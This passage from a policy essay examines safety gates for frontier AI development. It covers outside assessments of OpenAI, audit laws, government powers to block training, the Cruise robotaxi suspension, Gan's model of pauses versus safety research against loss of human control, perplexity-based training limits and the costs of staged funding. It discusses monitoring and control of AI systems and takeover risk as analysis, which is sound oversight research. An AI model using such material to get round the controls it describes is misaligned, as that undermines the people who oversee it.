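Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that nobody gets access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and that the industry has no standard for embedded evaluation yet. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

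Mowshowitz raises what seems the more serious objection, that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may uncover a dangerous model, but confirming a pause would fall outside their main tasks. The assessors can investigate and report, but they have no veto. Transluce can, however, take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which has more power, and will give it an unredacted report. An evaluator who finds the evidence and a committee that must respond within a fixed time would together make a stronger gate than either would alone.

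If audits were required, the outside check would depend less on an invitation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Six companies signed the accord in September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company could therefore miss an assessment and face little more than embarrassment.

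Illinois has gone further by writing audits into law. A legal duty prevents a company from cancelling an audit when the result looks bad. But to work as a gate, an audit law must also say what the company has to stop doing after a bad report. Otherwise, the auditor supplies evidence and the company still decides whether to stop.

### A government power to block training

In his essay, Amodei calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for embedded evaluators with employee-like access. He also supports blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed.

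He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts alignment, security and safety work, so someone would have to decide which research counts as safety. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic currently decides this for itself.

An earlier draft bill from Anthropic was much weaker, according to Tech Trenches' account of a leak that Politico first reported in October. Only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt, and only by persuading a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A developer whose isolation had failed without causing harm could probably have continued. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, although an Anthropic policy lead said two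 days after the full text appeared that the company would change that part. The essay may show that Anthropic changed its mind, but it doesn't cite any bill text or sponsor.

Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts that required reports and tests will have much effect unless someone can act on them. A determined company could write one report to satisfy the law and keep another for its own decisions. The power to block training would partly answer that objection, but the agency would still need staff who could tell the two kinds of report apart.

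Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source, quotes a critic of the plan, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects the large laboratories to write the rules and keep out competitors who can't afford as many lawyers.

The worry about competition is reasonable, even though the rules would apply only to laboratories at or near the frontier. A 90-day wait would slow an established company's growth somewhat, but the company could still earn money from its existing models. A challenger with its first competitive model would have to pay its staff for three months with little income. Free government testing and a deadline for the agency's answer would reduce this disadvantage. Exempting challengers from the tests would not be justified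 if their models were equally dangerous.

Officials could also stop a laboratory for political reasons, or let a favoured one continue. The law could limit both by requiring a published threshold and written reasons, and by allowing a quick appeal to a court, with training suspended during the appeal. A regulator under these rules would have less freedom than a chief executive has now, and outsiders could more easily identify its mistakes.

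A government could also deal with the problem of rivals who keep going. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, other developers are told and pause related work. They resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. In the voluntary version, only public pressure enforces the pause. A regulator could enforce it within its own country, and a laboratory would then lose less of its lead by reporting a bad result.

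### What stopped Cruise

The robotaxi company Cruise is a useful test because California controlled its permits and General Motors (GM) controlled its funding. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver. Two days later, Cruise voluntarily stopped running driverless cars nationwide. By the end of the year, its chief executive had resigned and it had cut about a quarter of its staff.

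GM reduced its spending but put in another $850 million in June 2024. It ended funding for the robotaxi business only in December 2024, nearly 14 months after the suspension. By then it had invested more than $10 billion since 2016. GM said it stopped because of the time and money needed to expand the service, and because of growing competition.

California's permit gate took Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads, but it didn't by itself end the project. Cruise had already cost GM about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the accident. Waymo kept expanding under the same state permit system, so the rules did not make the business impossible. The suspension probably brought forward GM's decision to stop, because Cruise lost a year while the competitor GM worried about gained customers. If Cruise had been profitable, GM would have had good reason to fix the cars and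 apply again.

The case also shows how much a regulator depends on the company's evidence. The department said Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed that account. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The accident happened on a public street, where the victim and emergency workers could describe it, but a regulator trying to stop an unsafe training run would usually have no witnesses except the laboratory's staff and any evaluators it had let in.

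## What delay costs and whether it makes AI safer

Cruise lost a year to its suspension while Waymo kept expanding. A laboratory that stops at a safety gate could fall behind in the same way, and the public gains little if a less careful laboratory overtakes it. If a laboratory halts for six months and a rival two months behind it doesn't slow down, the dangerous capability arrives only two months later than it would have. That delay makes people safer only if someone uses it to find and fix faults.

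### A model of the trade-off

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) tries to calculate what the extra time is worth. Gan's model covers the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the laboratory gives 50% of it to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

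More computing speeds up capability research with diminishing returns, so four times the computing doubles the speed. Better models also help to build their successors, which makes research ten times faster by the end of the period. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects every later model. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its monthly hazard (roughly the chance that it happens in a given month) is

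hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, *k* is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, and pace is how fast *F* is rising. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. A slower laboratory is exposed to *h* for more months and faces the same total danger from *k*, so slowing down without learning anything can increase the risk.

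Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and about 40% if the government capped each company's risk. Gan treats that cap as a 12-month pause at the start. To get from 75% to 40%, each month of safety research at the usual 5% share has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, but nobody has measured how much it actually removes.

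Gan then compares six rules. All except the safety floor delay some stage of development by up to a year.

| Rule | What the laboratory does | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if safety research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Keeps the usual shares | 75% | 75% |
| Compute floors | Gives 7.7% to capability research, 25% to safety and the rest to customers | 16% | 60% |
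| Safety floor | Moves computing from customers to safety; capability research continues | 46% | 68% |
| Pause, all for customers | Stops all research for 12 months | 63% | 69% |
| Pause with safety work | Stops capability research for 12 months and gives its computing to safety | 20% | 54% |
| Older research models | Does capability research with the model of 21 months earlier | 68% | 87% |
| Risk ceiling | Slows down when hazard would exceed about 1.6% a month per company | 65% | Over 99% |

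(For the last column, Gan adjusts the settings so that each rule still uses the same year.)

The risk ceiling does badly because the full-speed hazard doesn't reach it until month 13, so the laboratory starts its extra safety work late. A lower hazard that lasts more months can add up to as much danger.

A laboratory that prepares for the ceiling does much better. In Gan's main example, the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows the normal development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it needs only 12.5% of it for capability research and can put the rest into safety. This keeps the hazard under the ceiling even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's fitted figure, and it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. But customers get nothing for 30 months, a loss of 13% of the value of five years' services.

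If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted figure, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the one-year limit on delay. Without protection, the strongest model would be about 57 times too dangerous. At the fitted productivity, reducing the danger that much would take at least 17.2 months, even if all computing went to safety. At 57% of that productivity, it would take at least 30 months, which is all the time the laboratory has.

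### Stopping the work or moving it to safety

The two pauses in the table are the most relevant to a staged budget because both stop capability research for a year. Using the freed computing to serve customers lowers the chance of catastrophe by 12 percentage points, while using it for safety research lowers the chance by 55 points. By the same formulas, a six-month stop at a gate removes about 23% of later hazard if the computing goes to customers and about 67% if it goes from capability to safety research. A gate that only withholds the next tranche therefore gives up most of the possible benefit, so the funding agreement should specify in advance how the laboratory will use the computing during a stop.

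The timing of a pause also matters. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months, when little time remains to use new safety knowledge. A year-long pause with safety work does the most good if it begins at the very start. The best starting point moves to about month nine if, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. A funder who saves most of the safety money for the last gate would probably spend it too late.

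Other forecasters put the starting risk much lower. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. The model also treats computing as the only input to safety research, although a laboratory can't hire and train hundreds of safety researchers in a month. It assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, and it leaves out rivals, apart from the one-year limit.

The ranking of the two pauses seems more reliable than the exact numbers. Gan modelled safety research in ten ways, and the pause with safety work lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least 20 percentage points in all of them. Even when a fifth of the computing labelled as safety research advanced capability, the pause lowered the risk by 49 points. But if safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would raise the risk by about five points, because the laboratory would spend longer operating dangerous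 models.

None of this fully applies to the refund agent, whose danger doesn't grow each month. If it fails gate 3, the developer mainly needs time and money to fix the fault.

### What rivals did in autumn 2026

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes an essay in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI's September pause came at a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure. They also complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

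Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models while they held back parts of their training. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, while its next pretraining run was on hold. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, by 18 November, according to a headline in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). So Anthropic's restraint did not lead its main rival to delay its releases.

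This is weak evidence about what a pause costs, because laboratories had started working on those models months earlier. A delay to pretraining in November would affect releases in 2027. The record also doesn't show that anyone sped up to take advantage of a competitor's pause.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

If every laboratory stopped at the same point, none would fall behind the others by stopping. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for measuring that point partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Altman backed the proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

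A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a large body of text, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

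Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity at scores below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could help produce a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, and that these would come faster than improvements in monitoring methods.

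Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a given score until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. This resembles a safety gate, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

Perplexity is more practical than most capability evaluations because developers can measure it with little compute throughout pretraining. They could therefore stop a run before it crossed the limit instead of waiting to test the finished model.

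Comparing losses between laboratories is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one laboratory's model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another's splits it into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.625. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, yet the second appears to have passed Pachocki's 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this problem, giving both models 0.2. The laboratories would still need to use the same text, preferably a secret set held by an outside evaluator.

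A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. A laboratory could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep improving the model through reinforcement learning. Pachocki also proposes using "other measurements", and the limit would depend heavily on what they were.

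*People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay by Altman and Brockman, calls for a limit on how smart AI may become relative to people, in addition to safeguards at each capability threshold, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. Altman says the limit could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. But nobody has shown how to measure people and models on one scale, and perplexity scores don't provide one.

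### Waiting periods between models

Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, estimates how much delay would come from Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next one, and from the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
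|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and the longer wait assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. In the same forecasts, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A waiting period delays these capabilities more because it repeatedly slows the process by which models speed up their own development.

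Gan's results are a reason not to rely on waiting periods alone. Even with a 21-month lag, using older models for research lowered the chance of catastrophe by only seven percentage points. The lag slows the laboratory most near the end, when the models are most dangerous to operate, and leaves safety research at its usual 5%. Anthropic's exemption for safety work could make its version more useful than Gan's, because safety researchers can use the newest model while capability researchers wait.

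### Months or years

Lifland supports waiting periods but doesn't think they come close to solving the problem. He argues that making the risk very small requires slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

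Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects great benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He gives no test for deciding this, so the promise has the same weakness as a safety gate without a threshold.

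Much of the disagreement is about how productive safety research is. If a year or two of work can remove most of the danger, Amodei's approach could succeed within American laboratories' lead. If safety research is half as productive as Gan's fitted figure, staying under the risk ceiling delays development by 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need only about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. On those numbers, Lifland is right that a single country can't slow down for long enough. But Gan's inputs come from Lifland's own organisation, so this is not independent support for Lifland.

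OpenAI's 11-day pause shows that a short stop can fix weaknesses in monitoring and isolation. It is much weaker evidence of how long it takes to make a model trustworthy, which Lifland and Amodei disagree about.

Lifland also has doubts about gates. He would rather limit the computing power used for AI research than block a model until its developer shows that it is safe, because nobody can yet assess the risks well enough to avoid disputed judgements. He still wants governments to be able to block dangerous training, since the alternative is to trust the companies. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would slow both harmless and dangerous research.

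### What waiting does inside a project

For most projects, which aren't racing to build superintelligence, a delay at a gate can mean extra salaries and lost staff. Suppose the refund agent's developer has a team of ten, each costing $15,000 a month, and the retailer takes two months too long to decide at gate 3. Keeping the team for those two months costs $300,000. If the developer can't afford that and four people leave, their replacements may need months to learn the system. In the meantime, there may be nobody who remembers why the payment limits work as they do.

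Counting a missing decision as a fail protects customers, but it also means the developer loses funding when the managers are slow. Bridge funding can correct this. The retailer could pay the team for up to two months when the retailer is late, and pay only for repairs and testing when the developer has failed the gate. The agent would gain no new permissions in either case. The payments need a firm end date, because repeated extensions would keep the project funded without it ever passing the gate.

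A sound project can also lose its funding because investors have run out of money or lost interest in the field. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf call this financing risk in *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017). Investors can protect a company by giving it more money at the start, but they then give up part of their option to stop funding it. Financing risk does the most harm to the most innovative projects, because the option to stop is worth most when investing in them.

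In the £100 million project used earlier to show the value of testing first, staging is worth £38 million if the project has a 30% chance of being sound and the remaining £90 million is certain to be available after a pass. If there is a 20% chance that the remaining money will be gone, staging is worth £28.4 million, still far better than paying everything at once. But if the project has a 90% chance of being sound, staging is worse than paying everything at once when the chance that the money will be gone exceeds about 6%.

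The funder can avoid this choice by placing the £90 million with a neutral party, who releases it to the developer after a pass or returns it to the funder after a final fail. The funder then loses whatever it could have earned on the money elsewhere. At 5% for a year, that loss would be £4.5 million, which would reduce staging's advantage over full payment for the 90% project from £9 million to £4.5 million. Small developers would benefit most, because a frontier laboratory can usually find another backer.

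Gates can also make a team too cautious in its research. Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) models a worker who can use a known method or explore a new one. In this model, the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-run success. A gate that ends a team's funding at the first failure punishes early failure instead, which can push the team toward known methods.

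Suppose the refund team can build a standard monitoring system that has a 90% chance of passing the gate, or try a much better design that has a 40% chance. If failing ends the project, the team will choose the standard design. If the team can fall back on the standard design after the better one fails, its chance of passing rises to 94% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9), so it has good reason to try the better design first.

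A free second attempt can also reward a developer for rushing, as in the earlier example of the $1 billion capability payment. The retailer can reduce that risk by asking the team to declare the experiment and the fallback before the stage begins. After a failure, the retailer should also keep the team employed long enough to try again, but hold the agent at its current autonomy level.

### Chips that the laboratory has already ordered

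Frontier laboratories have much less room to stage their spending. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers, about twice the $212 billion in cash it held after its stock market listing. It will have to pay much of the rest from future revenue, which depends on new models, so a long pause would reduce its income without reducing these commitments. OpenAI is in a similar position, with $138 billion in agreements with Amazon alone.

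A gate just before a training run comes too late to control this spending. The laboratory would have to stage its orders, for example by committing to one data centre and buying an option on the next. It could also pay for the right to cancel or suspend a contract. Suppose it rents 100,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each, or $1.75 billion, and the supplier charges 10% more for a contract that the laboratory can suspend. If a gate would stop the work for half the year, the extra $175 million is worth paying only if the chance of a stop is above about 18%. If the laboratory could recover three-quarters of the chips' value during the stop by using them for other work, the chance would have to be above about 57%.

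The supplier would probably charge more than 10%, because a safety problem that stops one laboratory may well stop several, and their simultaneous cancellations would leave its data centres idle. If only one laboratory stopped, the supplier could rent that laboratory's chips to a competitor, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. Letting the laboratory keep the chips but restricting their use is often safer, which fits Gan's finding that computing does the most good when it moves to safety research.

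### Who pays

A ring-fenced safety budget prepares a laboratory to use chips freed by a veto for safety research. It reserves a minimum share of computing for safety at all times, so the laboratory has staff and experiments ready when a gate stops other work. Gan's safety floor cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 46% without delaying development. But the returns diminish. By Gan's formula, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% makes safety research only about 62% faster. The reserved chips would also need the same outside checks as chips freed by a veto.

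The safety floor makes services slower or more expensive for customers. Customers also lose out when a plan keeps both the ceiling and the deadline. At the fitted productivity, the plan Gan finds with the smallest loss gives up 4.1% of the value of services over five years, but about half over the first two. People waiting for a medical treatment that AI might help discover could lose far more than an average customer, and no refund would make up for it.

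If nobody delays, most of the danger falls on the public, including people who never use the product. How much delay is reasonable depends on the starting risk. If full speed carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, giving up 13% of five years' services to cut that chance to 8% would be an easy choice. If the risk were 1%, the same sacrifice could remove at most one percentage point. Many people would still make that sacrifice to avoid an irreversible catastrophe, but it would be much harder to justify to a patient who needed those services.
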